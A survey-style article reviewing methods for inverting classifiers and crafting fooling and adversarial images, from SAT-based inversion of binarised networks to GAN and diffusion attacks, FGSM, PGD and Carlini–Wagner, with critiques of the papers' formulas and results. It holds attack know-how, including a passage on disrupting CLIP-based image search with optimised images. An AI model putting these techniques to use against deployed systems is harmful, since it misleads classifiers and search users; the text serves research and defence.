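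The program they describe is more restricted. It always uses the logits that add up to zero, although other sets would also work. Discarding small singular values can rule out solutions that depend on those directions. The experiments used the SELU activation function, which has no outputs below about −1.76, so a pseudo-inverse can give hidden values that no input produces.

The noise is also small, with a scale of 0.1. In the two-layer example, the step from the first hidden solution to the second is as long as the first solution. If the noise has a standard deviation of a tenth of that length, the second solution lies ten standard deviations away and the program would almost never find it. Although the mathematics allows for "all possible inputs", the program samples only a small region of them.

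Pattichis and colleagues tested this method on networks with one, two and six linear layers, with accuracies between 91.5% and 96.9%. The images from the single-layer network look a little like digits, and those from the deeper ones look random. They conclude that the images become more random as the network becomes more complex, and connect this to the bias-variance trade-off in statistics. But the algorithm adds noise at every layer, and inverting the activations can magnify it, so six layers would give noisier images than one even if the networks had learned equally sensible features. All the evidence for both methods comes from MNIST, where it was already easy in 2014 to make unreadable images that a network classifies with high confidence.

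### Splitting the problem between layers

The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which Wong applied to network inversion in 2017, falls between inverting the layers one by one and searching through the whole network. It gives every layer's output its own variable, as if the layers were separate problems, but requires each variable to equal what the previous layer produces. The method improves one set of variables at a time, holding the others fixed. After each round it increases the penalty on any remaining mismatch between layers, and it stops when the mismatches are negligible.

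None of these steps requires differentiating through the entire network, so ADMM can handle activation functions that have corners or flat parts, such as the ReLU. However, it has to store variables for every layer, and it has no general guarantee of finding a solution for deep networks. If it stops early, the stored values don't quite match what the layers would compute, so the input has to be run through the real network to check its label. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada describe a related training method in which one of the repeated steps solves a small inversion problem by finding a hidden vector that is close to what the earlier layers produce but gives a better output.

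### Solving for the input exactly

With some networks it is possible to do away with approximation altogether. A binarised network restricts its weights and its hidden values to +1 and −1. Take a neuron with three such inputs and the weights (1, −1, 1), which outputs +1 when the weighted sum is at least zero. The sum is positive whenever at least two inputs agree with the signs of their weights. If "true" stands for +1, the neuron therefore outputs +1 exactly when

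(x₁ or not x₂) and (x₁ or x₃) and (not x₂ or x₃).

Writing out every neuron this way turns the network into one long logical formula. A SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make such a formula true, can then predict the label for a fixed input or invert the network by finding an input that produces a fixed label.

Suhail, Chakraborty and Sethi (2024), in *Network Inversion of Binarised Neural Nets*, did this for a network with 100 inputs, 20 hidden units and ten outputs, trained on MNIST digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. The formula had over 60,000 variables and 100,000 clauses (the bracketed parts). They required the label "2" and drew 100 solutions with a sampler that picks roughly evenly among them. The network labelled every one "2", as the formula guarantees, but several of those shown in the paper look nothing like a 2. All were valid images because the formula allows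 only two values per pixel.

The network was only about 75% accurate, so its odd preferences are weak evidence of how a good classifier behaves. The method is more interesting for its guarantee that the SAT solver stops either with an input or with a proof that none exists. When a gradient search fails, the label may still be reachable from a different starting point. Suhail and colleagues proved that a poorly trained network on 5-by-5 images labels no input "8". A computer could also have shown this by trying all 33.6 million possible images. With 100 pixels there are about 10³⁰ images, too many to try, so only reasoning about the formula can prove that a label is unreachable.

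*Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (2019) proves that inverting even a two-layer network with binary inputs is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in every case as networks grow. The proof builds a network with one hidden unit for each clause of a logical formula. Each unit outputs 1 if the input violates its clause and 0 otherwise, so finding an input that makes every hidden unit output 0 also finds a solution to the formula.

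Better solvers help in practice. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) describes a solver that handles each neuron as a single constraint instead of translating it into many clauses. For each neuron, the solver keeps counts of the inputs already set to true and those still undecided, and uses these to detect when the neuron's output is settled. Ordinary networks have fractional weights and take pixels with many grey levels as inputs, so this encoding doesn't carry over to them directly.

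### Newer image models and vision-language models

Tests on newer systems cover image classifiers and models that match pictures with captions, but not chat assistants that accept images. Those assistants reply in free text and don't usually give a probability for each of a fixed list of classes.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) tested convolutional networks by starting from a photograph that the network labels correctly. He then changes the image by following the gradient that preserves the label, while keeping the image at least a set distance from the original. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the networks kept the original label with almost 100% confidence even at an L2 distance of 16, which is a typical change of 0.29 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack also worked on ImageNet photographs with ResNet-152.

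Borji describes the most altered images as colour noise that no person could label. But a second network, trained separately, still labelled 48.5% of the altered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When he instead added random noise of the same size, the second network's accuracy fell to about 15%. So the search preserves more of the original object than random noise does. His trial with human viewers supports the claim that people do worse than the attacked network, but it had only five participants.

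CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, has no fixed list of classes. It turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers and measures how closely they point in the same direction, using cosine similarity. A perfect match scores 1, but a photograph with a fitting caption typically scores only about 0.3. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) exploited the range above 0.3 that such pairs typically leave unused. They searched for a single image that matches many captions by maximising its similarity to whichever caption currently fits worst.

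Freiberger and colleagues used 1,000 gradient steps to turn a random image into one that scored 0.54 or 0.55 with each of the titles of ten famous paintings, including the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica*. The real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles, and random noise scored no more than 0.18. In a second test, one image optimised for 25 ImageNet classes outscored 99.92% of the real photographs from those classes. They also ran a search without the model's weights, using an evolutionary algorithm to adjust the input of an image generator. The resulting image outscored 97.92% of the photographs, but the search evaluated about 1.4 million candidates.

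This failure differs slightly from 99.99% confidence in "lion", because a softmax choosing among ten titles that an image matches almost equally well would give none of them a clear majority. The problem arises in image search, where pictures are ranked by how well they match a caption, and the optimised image ranks first for every title it was optimised to match. On captions that nobody had targeted, it also outscored 87.3% of the photographs in the other 975 ImageNet classes.

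Freiberger and colleagues found the same weakness in BLIP and SigLIP, two later models trained in related ways. For these models, they changed each pixel of an existing picture by at most 15 of the 255 brightness levels, so the result still looked like a natural image, though one unrelated to the captions. *FoCLIP* (2025) also keeps the picture looking good while raising its similarity to a chosen text by an average of 27.3%. Converting the optimised images to greyscale cut their scores by 63.2%, compared with 8.5% for the originals, so much of the added similarity depended on colour.

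But someone who wants to disrupt an image search engine doesn't need a natural-looking picture. Freiberger and colleagues point out that putting images online for a crawler to collect may be enough, in which case no person has to look at them before they appear in the results.

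## Training a generator to invert a classifier

The searches described so far start over for every image. The alternative is to train a second network, a generator G, that takes a random vector z and a label and returns an image to which the classifier gives that label. Training updates the generator's weights and keeps the classifier's fixed. After training, producing an image takes one forward pass through the generator and doesn't require the classifier.

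This method follows gradients too. If φ stands for the generator's weights and L for the loss on an image x = G(z, label), the chain rule gives

∂L/∂φ = (∂x/∂φ)ᵀ ∇ₓL

The last factor is the input gradient. Gradient ascent uses it to adjust one image, while generator training backpropagates it through the generator to adjust the weights that produce every image. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, point out that artistic style transfer had already made the same change. The first version used Linden and Kindermann's 1989 inversion method to alter each picture by gradient, and a later version trained a network to approximate the result in a single pass.

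Whether a generator is worth training depends on how many fooling images one needs. If training takes as much computation as 1,000 separate searches, it makes sense for someone who needs 100,000 images but not for someone who needs ten. The generator also fits only the classifier it was trained against, so it may have to be trained again if the classifier is retrained.

### Telling the generator which label to aim for

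*Network Inversion of Convolutional Neural Nets* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025) reports that giving the generator a plain label didn't work well. *Network Inversion and Its Applications* (Suhail, Tang and Sethi, 2024), a longer account of the method, explains that the images for each label then lack variety. The method therefore encodes the label in two less direct ways.

For a classifier with ten classes, a softmax turns ten random numbers from a normal distribution into a probability vector, and the position of the largest entry is the label. The generator combines this vector with z and enlarges it to a 10-by-10 grid. It then takes in a "hot" matrix, a second 10-by-10 grid with ones in one row and in the column with the same index, and zeros elsewhere. Further layers enlarge the grid to a full image of 28 by 28 or 32 by 32 pixels. Heavy dropout, which sets randomly chosen hidden values to zero,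 adds variation.

Suhail and colleagues argue that the generator explores more of the input space because it has to learn how the vector encodes the label. That may be true for the vector alone, but the index of the matrix's hot row is the label, so the generator can get the label from the matrix without decoding the vector. They don't report an experiment that removes either the vector or the matrix and measures the difference.

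### Why one loss term isn't enough

The obvious loss is cross-entropy, −ln qₖ, where qₖ is the classifier's probability for the chosen class k. Suhail and Sethi report that this leads to mode collapse, in which the generator returns nearly the same image whatever z it receives. The loss doesn't penalise this. If the generator finds an image that the classifier labels "3" with 99.99% confidence and returns it whenever the chosen class is 3, the loss is 0.0001 and its gradient almost vanishes. The generator could therefore achieve a near-zero loss on all ten digits by memorising one such image for each.

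They therefore add two terms:

L = α · KL(P‖Q) + β · (−ln qₖ) + γ · (average of cos θᵢⱼ)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over the classes. It measures how far the classifier's output Q is from the random probability vector P, and is zero when they match. Since every P is different, the generator has to produce images that the classifier scores differently, rather than one image per class, although very small changes to an image might be enough.

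The KL term also pulls against high confidence. When ten normally distributed numbers go through a softmax, the largest probability is typically only about 0.3. The KL term therefore favours a confidence of about 0.3, while cross-entropy favours 1. If we ignore the third term, the loss is lowest at

qₖ = (αpₖ + β) / (α + β)

With equal weights, this gives a confidence of 0.65. Suhail and Sethi don't report their weights here, but *TIE* (Suhail, Afroz and Sethi, 2025), which describes a defence that uses the same kind of generator, sets α to 0.1 and β to 1. With those weights, the best compromise is a confidence of about 0.94, if cross-entropy still uses the hard label.

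### The sign of the diversity term

The third term compares the images in a batch with one another. The classifier's last layers turn each image into a feature vector, and θᵢⱼ is the angle between the vectors for images i and j. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Minimising the average cosine pushes the vectors apart, so the term encourages diversity as intended.

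The TIE paper prints the average of 1 − cos θᵢⱼ instead. This is 0 for identical features and 1 for perpendicular ones, so minimising it makes the features more similar and would worsen mode collapse. The term also has a large weight, which rises from 10 to 100. The paper describes the term as enforcing diversity and the rising weight as encouraging wider exploration, so the formula is most likely missing a minus sign. An implementation should minimise the average of cos θᵢⱼ itself.

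Even with the right sign, the cosine term doesn't guarantee varied images. In a batch of N images, the average cosine can't fall below −1/(N − 1), and it reaches that minimum if half the features point one way and the other half point the opposite way. Two images, each filling half the batch, could therefore score as well as a batch of entirely different ones. When Suhail and colleagues plotted the features of their inverted images, each class formed two clusters, and more clusters appeared as they raised the weight of the cosine term. It is unclear whether this weakness in the term explains the clusters.

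Their longer paper adds a fourth term that prevents the shortcut. This term penalises the squared difference between the identity matrix and the Gram matrix, which is the table of dot products between all pairs of feature lists. The penalty is zero only if the feature lists all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. It penalises opposite features as heavily as identical ones.

Images with the same label can have perpendicular features. If the last layer turns, say, 128 features into ten logits, its null space has at least 118 dimensions, and the generator can separate images along those without changing the label. Both terms therefore reward differences between features, which needn't correspond to visible differences between the images.

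### Counterfeits

The main change Suhail and Sethi made to produce their counterfeits was to replace the random probability vectors with one-hot vectors, which have a 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. They also applied the KL divergence between the one-hot vector and the classifier's output, and say this makes the classifier confident.

In fact, with a one-hot target the KL divergence is the same as the cross-entropy. Every pᵢ except pₖ is zero, so the sum has only one term left:

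KL(P‖Q) = 1 · ln(1/qₖ) = −ln qₖ

The first two terms of the loss therefore add up to −(α + β) ln qₖ, so using both is equivalent to using cross-entropy alone with a larger weight relative to the diversity terms. Confidence rises because, with the hard target, no term pulls the probability back towards 0.3, and perhaps also because of the extra weight.

The change has a cost. The random vectors gave the generator a different target for each image, whereas the one-hot version has just ten targets. Variety now has to come from z, the dropout and the two diversity terms. (One sentence in the paper's results still describes random softmaxed vectors, presumably left over from the earlier version.)

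Suhail and Sethi tested the method on four datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained a simple convolutional classifier and then a generator to invert it. The classifiers assigned near-perfect confidence to the counterfeits they display, which cover all ten classes of each dataset.

These results show that such images exist for four small classifiers, but the paper gives no success rate over a large sample, so readers can't tell how reliably the generator makes them. The longer paper mentions an "inversion accuracy" above 95%, but this counts images that get the requested label at any confidence, and the generator was trained until it reached that level. Suhail and Sethi also don't measure how far the counterfeits are from the nearest training images. That distance matters because they claim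 that the classifier is confident about inputs unlike its training data.

The paper doesn't compare its method with other attacks either. Nguyen and colleagues reached 99.99% confidence on MNIST in 2014 without training a generator, so near-perfect scores on small images aren't evidence that the newer method finds anything a search would miss. Its possible advantages are speed and variety, but the paper measures neither. The largest images tested are 32 by 32 pixels and the classifiers have ten classes, so it is also unknown whether the method would work on an ImageNet model.

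Suhail and colleagues had already used one-hot conditioning for the opposite goal of reconstructing images that resemble the training data. That version needs more loss terms, including penalties for noisy images and for pixel values outside the valid range, so high confidence alone evidently isn't enough to make the generator produce images like the training data.

### Searching inside a generator of realistic images

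Suhail and Sethi's generator is trained without real images, so it has no examples from which to learn what a digit looks like. Another method is to train a generator on real images first, then search its outputs for images that the classifier gets wrong. Images found this way tend to be recognisable.

Song and colleagues did this with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator together with a second network, the discriminator, which tries to tell generated images from real ones. Their variant also has an auxiliary classifier c, separate from the classifier f under attack, which helps the generator to produce the class it is given. To get a 3 that f labels "8", they freeze all the networks, set the generator's label to 3 and search for a z that minimises the sum of three terms:

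1. −ln f(8 | image), which is small when the attacked classifier is confident in "8".
2. A penalty on any entry of z that moves more than a set amount from a random starting point z⁰.
3. −ln c(3 | image), which is small when the auxiliary classifier still sees a 3.

The second term again reduces repetition, since searches from different starting points might otherwise all end at the same image. The third term helps only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. That is an assumption, so Song and colleagues still use the crowd workers' labels to decide what counts as a success.

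Song and colleagues first attacked two MNIST classifiers whose mathematical guarantees imply that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel can succeed on at most 35% of images for one classifier and 5.8% for the other. They generated images that the classifiers labelled differently from the requested digit, and people recognised that digit in 86.6% and 88.8% of them. The rate was lowest for the digit 1, at 48.3% and 57.3%. These results don't contradict the guarantees, which don't cover newly generated images.

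Classifiers trained to resist perturbations did little better against this attack. On one such MNIST network it succeeded 85.2% of the time, while the best published perturbation attack succeeded 10.4% of the time. These rates are only roughly comparable, because the perturbation attack had a limit on distance but could aim for any wrong label. When people saw a generated digit next to a real one, they picked out the generated one 76.8% of the time, compared with 92.9% for images from a perturbation attack strong enough to succeed about as often. The generated images were also fairly specific to the classifier they targeted, as the other classifiers tested still labelled between 77.1% and 95.1% of the successful images correctly.

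In a slightly modified version of this attack, Song and colleagues also let the search add a little noise to the generated image. If the generator returned real test images instead of new ones, searching over that noise would be close to a standard perturbation attack.

Each of these images still requires its own search. *AT-GAN* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by retraining the generator. A copy of a GAN generator is trained to produce images that the attacked classifier mislabels, while a second loss term keeps each image close to what the original generator would draw from the same z. After training, the copy can turn any random z into an attack in one pass. On three of four normally trained MNIST classifiers, over 98% of attacks succeeded. The method is in effect a perturbation attack on generated images, with the changes built into the generator's weights. It assumes that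 an image close to the original output still shows the same digit.

### Diffusion models

Most recent work replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, which starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps until a picture remains. The attacker can intervene at every step. In *ScoreAdv* (2025), for example, the diffusion model first produces a slightly cleaner image, and the attack then shifts that image along the input gradient to make the wrong label more probable. The next denoising step tends to remove changes that look unnatural. AdvDiff, by Dai and colleagues, introduced this kind of guidance and has become a common baseline.

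Unlike the GAN search, these attacks work on large photographs. *NatADiff* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public text-to-image model, against standard ImageNet classifiers. Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed version of the image, so the classifier's gradient must pass back through the decoder that turns this version into pixels. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, reports success rates near 100% against leading robust classifiers for another method. That method leaves the most important regions of the image largely unchanged.

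Such a rate means little unless people still see the intended class, and stronger guidance makes that less likely. *DPAC* (2025) describes how stronger guidance makes the image match the attacker's target label better but lowers its quality. To reduce this problem, it splits the classifier's gradient into two parts, one along the direction in which images become more or less likely under the diffusion model and one perpendicular to it. Keeping only the perpendicular part gives the same initial gain in the target label's score with a smaller push, and makes the image less unrealistic.

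An attacker without the classifier's weights can get a direction from the diffusion model itself. Bayes' rule gives

∇ ln p(y | x) = ∇ ln p(x | y) − ∇ ln p(x)

The diffusion model can estimate both terms on the right by denoising once with the class as a condition and once without. The difference between the estimates points towards images that the diffusion model associates with class y. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses this direction to push an image towards a competing class, and uses its limited queries to the attacked classifier for separate adjustments. The direction helps only if the diffusion model and the classifier associate similar images with the class.

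In *Deceptive Diffusion*, Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024) train a diffusion model on images that an ordinary attack has already altered. The model then needs no guidance to generate new adversarial images, which don't correspond to any particular real image.

### Generators that alter a real image

A generator can also learn to make perturbation attacks. Baluja and Fischer's networks take a real image and return an altered copy, which the frozen classifier should assign to a fixed target class. The loss has one term for the squared difference between the two images and one for the difference between the classifier's output and a desired output.

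They take the classifier's original probabilities, raise the target class to 1.5 times the largest of them, and rescale so that the total is 1. If the classifier was certain that an image shows a 3 and the target is 7, the desired output is 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "3". This is enough to change the label, and keeping the other classes in their original order means the image needs to change less. The counterfeits can use a one-hot vector, which puts full confidence in the target class, because there is no original image to preserve.

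On MNIST, success depended on how heavily training weighted similarity to the original digit. The altered digits received the target label 62% to 69% of the time with the heaviest weighting and 89% to 96% with the lightest, which made the digits harder to recognise. The attacks carried over poorly to a classifier with the same architecture but different starting weights, which gave the target label only 15.7% of the time. For ImageNet, 20 generators were trained, each within hours. One of them, aimed at "soccer ball", added nearly the same ghostly piece of a ball to every photograph.

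That network had more or less learned a universal perturbation, a single pattern that changes the labels of many different images. *NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2018) trains a generator to produce such patterns deliberately. The generator turns ten random numbers into a pattern that changes no pixel by more than 10 brightness levels, and its loss falls as the classifier's confidence in its original label falls. To keep the generator from repeating one pattern, *NAG* adds two different patterns to the same photograph and rewards a large cosine distance between the classifier's outputs. The TIE formula also uses this distance, 1 − cos θ, but *NAG*'s loss subtracts it.

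Their patterns changed between 77.6% and 96.4% of labels across seven ImageNet classifiers. To measure the diversity they wanted, they counted the classes that accounted for 95% of the resulting labels on one classifier. They found 257, compared with 173 for an earlier method that computes one pattern at a time. Suhail and Sethi could similarly have counted how many clearly different counterfeits their generator makes for each class.

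*AdvFoolGen* (Ding, Thakur and Li, 2021) aims to produce images that fall between altered photographs and fooling images. Its generator takes a photograph plus a channel of faint noise, compresses both into a random code and generates a new image from that code. The loss rewards realism and similarity to the photograph, and is meant to push the classifier towards the two classes to which it assigns the lowest probability. The printed formula for this last part also appears to have the wrong sign. The resulting images keep some of the photograph's colours and patterns but look obviously altered.

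On CIFAR-10, AdvFoolGen's images initially changed the label 68.5% to 78.4% of the time, compared with 82% to 100% for five established attacks. Against an adversarially trained classifier, AdvFoolGen still succeeded about 60% to 65% of the time, while the established attacks fell to between 9% and 41%.

But it isn't clear that the classifier is wrong in all these successes. Ding and colleagues count any change from the original photograph's label, but they also say that people would struggle to label the altered images consistently. If nobody can say what an image shows, a new label isn't obviously wrong. After they retrained the classifier with an eleventh class for their images, it still put between 27.3% and 58.1% of new ones in one of the ten ordinary classes. They count all of these as successes for the attack, even when the classifier picks the class of the original photograph. The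 established attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time after retraining, but for them only a wrong class counted.

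## How inversion and gradient-based attacks differ

One formula covers both inversion and the attacks that alter a photograph:

minimise L(f(x), t) + λR(x) over all allowed x

Here t is the target label, and the loss L falls as the classifier f favours that label more strongly. R penalises images the attacker would rather avoid, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The allowed images are usually those with pixel values between 0 and 1. An attacker who would accept any wrong label can set L to the negative of the loss for the correct label.

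A perturbation attack starts at a real image x₀, and either the penalty or the allowed set keeps x close to it. Inversion starts at noise or a blank image and uses either no penalty or an image prior as the penalty. Both usually follow the same input gradient.

### Four attacks that start from a real image

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They looked for the smallest change r that gives an image a chosen wrong label while keeping its pixels in range. The condition f(x₀ + r) = t is either true or false, so it has no useful gradient. They therefore minimised

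c|r| + L(f(x₀ + r), t)

which is the common formula with distance as the penalty and c as its weight. Their solver, L-BFGS, estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients, and the version they used respects the pixel limits.

The search has to run for several values of c. If c is too large, the image barely moves and keeps its label. If c is too small, the label changes but the image moves further than necessary. The closest adversarial image should therefore come from the largest c that still works. (The paper says the smallest, which would be right if c multiplied the loss instead.)

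Szegedy and colleagues found a close adversarial image for every sample they tried. Their results on MNIST show that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. Adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel brought a network's accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51%, even though it made the digits hardly readable.

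Goodfellow and colleagues wanted a cheaper attack, so they treated the loss near x₀ as a straight line. If g is the input gradient of the loss for the correct label, a small change η raises that loss by about η·g. Suppose no pixel may change by more than ε. Each pixel then contributes most if it moves by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its own gradient entry. This gives

x = x₀ + ε sign(g)

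and the loss rises by about ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). This is the *fast gradient sign method*. It needs one gradient and no distance penalty, because the budget already limits the change. For a chosen target, the attacker subtracts the sign of the gradient of the target's loss instead.

*Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes a software library of standard attacks, but its printed formula for the fast gradient sign method omits the sign function. Without that function, each pixel would change in proportion to its gradient, and some could change by more than ε.

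Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

where L is here the loss for the correct label y, α is the step size, and Π moves the result back to the nearest allowed image. With an L-infinity budget, Π simply clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. The search starts from a random point inside the budget.

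Mądry and colleagues restarted the gradient-based search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. For each image, the final losses were very similar, with no outliers, but the resulting adversarial images were about as far apart as random points within the perturbation budget. So even a small budget allows many solutions, and the starting point determines which one the search finds, as in inversion.

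Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to minimising the distance, but replaced the cross-entropy loss with a difference between logits. Their attack minimises

‖x − x₀‖² + c · max(largest other logit − target logit, −κ)

With κ = 0, the second term stops falling once the target class has the largest logit, and then only the distance matters. To keep pixels in range, Carlini and Wagner write each one as (tanh v + 1)/2 and search over v, which can be any real number.

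Carlini and Wagner tested seven losses on MNIST, and the worst needed changes to the image about three times as large as the best. For a loss that penalised target probabilities below 0.5, the best value of c, the weight on the loss, averaged about a million. The gradient of that probability is tiny near the real image, so c has to be very large to move the search. The gradient then grows rapidly, and the search overshoots. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's search got stuck near its starting image because the gradient there was also tiny.

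This attack gets closer to inversion as the parameter κ increases. If the target logit leads every other logit by κ in a ten-class network, the target's probability is at least 1/(1 + 9 exp(−κ)). Setting κ to 11.4 therefore requires a confidence of 99.99%. With κ this high and c large enough, the attack becomes gradient inversion that starts from a photograph.

| Method | Starts from | Loss | Penalty | Allowed images |
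|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS attack | a real image | cross-entropy for the target | distance from the real image | pixel range |
| Fast gradient sign method | a real image | minus the cross-entropy for the correct label | none | within ε of the real image |
| PGD | a random point within ε of a real image | minus the cross-entropy for the correct label | none | within ε of the real image |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | a real image | difference between logits | squared distance from the real image | pixel range |
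| Gradient inversion | noise, or a blank or average image | cross-entropy for the target, or minus its logit | none, or an image prior | pixel range |

Many definitions of an adversarial example exclude the last row. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) require an adversarial example to look like a valid input to a human. Carlini and Wagner also exclude voice commands that people can't understand, because such commands aren't similar to an original recording.

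### The same classifier from a different start

The three-input classifier from earlier has the score s = x₁ − 2x₂ + 2x₃ and predicts class A when s is positive. The real input x₀ = (1, 1, 0) has a score of −1, so the classifier predicts class B with a confidence of 0.73.

A sign step towards class A adds ε(1, −1, 1) to the input, which raises the score by ε(1 + 2 + 2) = 5ε. The label flips once ε exceeds 0.2. At exactly 0.2, the input is (1.2, 0.8, 0.2) and the score is zero. If inputs can't exceed 1, the first one can't rise because it starts at 1, so the step adds only 4ε to the score and ε has to exceed 0.25 to flip the label.

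The smallest change, measured by the L2 norm, moves the input along w = (1, −2, 2) and reaches the boundary at about (1.11, 0.78, 0.22), a distance of 1/3. PGD's extra steps help only if the gradient changes as the input moves. Here the gradient is the same everywhere, so PGD has no advantage over the single sign step.

Now suppose we run the Carlini–Wagner attack without a limit on the inputs. Moving by a times w gives a score of −1 + 9a and a squared distance of 9a². With κ = 0, the best a is c/2 until it reaches 1/9. So if c is below 2/9 the label doesn't change, and if c is above 2/9 the attack stops at the boundary. (It needs a slightly positive κ to cross it.)

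A confidence of 99% requires a score of 4.595. Setting κ = 4.595 and c to 1.25 or more moves the input by 0.622 times w, to about (1.62, −0.24, 1.24). Inversion from x₀ with no distance penalty ends at the same point if it stops at 99%. The perturbation attack and the inversion therefore follow the same line, but the inversion goes 5.6 times as far.

Inversion from (0, 0, 0) ended at (0.511, −1.021, 1.021). Subtracting this from the new result gives (1.11, 0.78, 0.22), which is the part of x₀ in the classifier's null space. The search never changes this part, so a search that starts from a photograph keeps the parts of it that don't affect the classifier's output, and a search that starts from static keeps some of the static. This may help explain why the two kinds of attack produce such different pictures.

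### One gradient step from noise

Goodfellow and colleagues used a single gradient step on real images and on noise. On real MNIST digits with ε = 0.25, the sign method made a maxout network (a network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums) mislabel 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A softmax classifier without hidden layers mislabelled 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A change of 0.25 per pixel is visible, but people can still read the digits. On ImageNet, an ε of 0.007 was enough to make GoogLeNet label a panda a gibbon.

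For CIFAR-10, they also started from random noise, feeding 1,000 noise images to a convolutional maxout network. The network gave some class a probability above 0.5 for 93.4% of them. It labeled 49.7% of these misclassified images as frogs and none as airplanes, cars, horses, ships or trucks. Noise alone is therefore enough to get a confident label, but it doesn't let the attacker choose which one.

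To choose the label, they added a multiple of the gradient of the target class's probability to each noise image. One step produced the chosen class 75.3% of the time on average. The rate was 100% for both frogs and trucks, although the network hadn't labelled any of the unaltered noise images a truck. Airplanes were hardest, at 24.7%. An attacker can draw new noise and try again, so getting the airplane label takes about four attempts on average.

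The paper is unclear about how the gradient-based attack works. The text describes adding the gradient itself, but the caption under the sample images describes a sign step and defines success as a probability of at least 50% for "airplane". Neither gives the step size.

On real CIFAR-10 images, the sign method with ε = 0.1 caused an error rate of 87.15%. Any wrong label counted as an error, whereas the noise had to get a particular label, so this result doesn't show that real images are easier to attack than noise. Both attacks compute one gradient and take one step, but starting from a test image gives a mislabeled picture of, say, a frog, while starting from noise gives a fooling image.

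Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that the evolutionary search used by Nguyen and colleagues was overkill, at least outside ImageNet. That is fair if the attacker only needs the network to choose a label, but Nguyen and colleagues wanted confidence of 99% or more, and the reported success rates don't show how often a single step reaches that. Goodfellow and colleagues also warn that one step may work less well with more classes, because it can also raise the score of another class.

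### Do the inputs fool other networks?

An attacker without access to a network can attack a similar one and hope the attack also works on the target. To test this for fooling images, Nguyen and colleagues trained two ImageNet networks with the same design but different random starting weights. They evolved 1,000 patterned images on each network and tested each set on the other network.

The two networks gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images, but both were more than 99% confident in that label for only 6.1%. On MNIST, the figures were 46.0% and 27.3%. When the labels matched, the network used in the search was nearly always more confident. Transfer between different designs was weaker. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet's label on 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet. With 1,000 classes, these rates are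 still far above chance.

An attacker can't rely on transfer like this to get a particular label with near certainty, but may do better if any confident label is enough. If the original network labels an image "baseball" and the other labels it "remote control" with 99% confidence, the image has fooled both, but Nguyen and colleagues don't count it as a match. These results also come from patterned images, and images made by gradient inversion may transfer differently.

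How well a perturbation attack transfers to another network depends heavily on the size of the change. Szegedy and colleagues trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training set and made adversarial digits for one of them. The other mislabelled only 5.9% of these digits. When they enlarged the same changes from a root-mean-square size of 0.062 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with under 3% for random noise of that size. Their attack looks for the smallest change that works, so it stops just past the target network's boundary, and another network's boundary may be slightly further away.

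Transfer also depends on the types of network involved. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) tests a basic attack made on a combination of four convolutional networks. The attack succeeded at least 99.4% of the time on those networks, but its success rate on four transformers ranged from 32.2% on ViT to 67.5% on Visformer. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that attacks made on Inception-v3, a convolutional network, succeeded much less often on the transformer ViT-B/16 than attacks made on ViT-B/16 did on Inception-v3.

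Better attacks reduce this gap. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches the compressed codes of a generative model instead of pixels. Its attacks made on ResNet-50 succeeded on four transformers 86.5% of the time on average, 13.7 percentage points more than the best earlier method. The network used to make the images also matters. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) finds that adversarial images lower the accuracy of other networks more when they are made on adversarially trained networks than on standard ones.

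These rates aren't comparable with Nguyen and colleagues' figures. Transfer studies usually count any wrong label as a success, and *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) defines its success rate this way. Goodfellow and colleagues' results are more comparable because they measured how often two networks gave the same wrong label. When their maxout network mislabelled an altered MNIST digit, a simple softmax classifier gave the same wrong label 54.6% of the time. This is close to the 46.0% for evolved MNIST images, although the networks and attacks differed.

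### Cost, data and what the results measure

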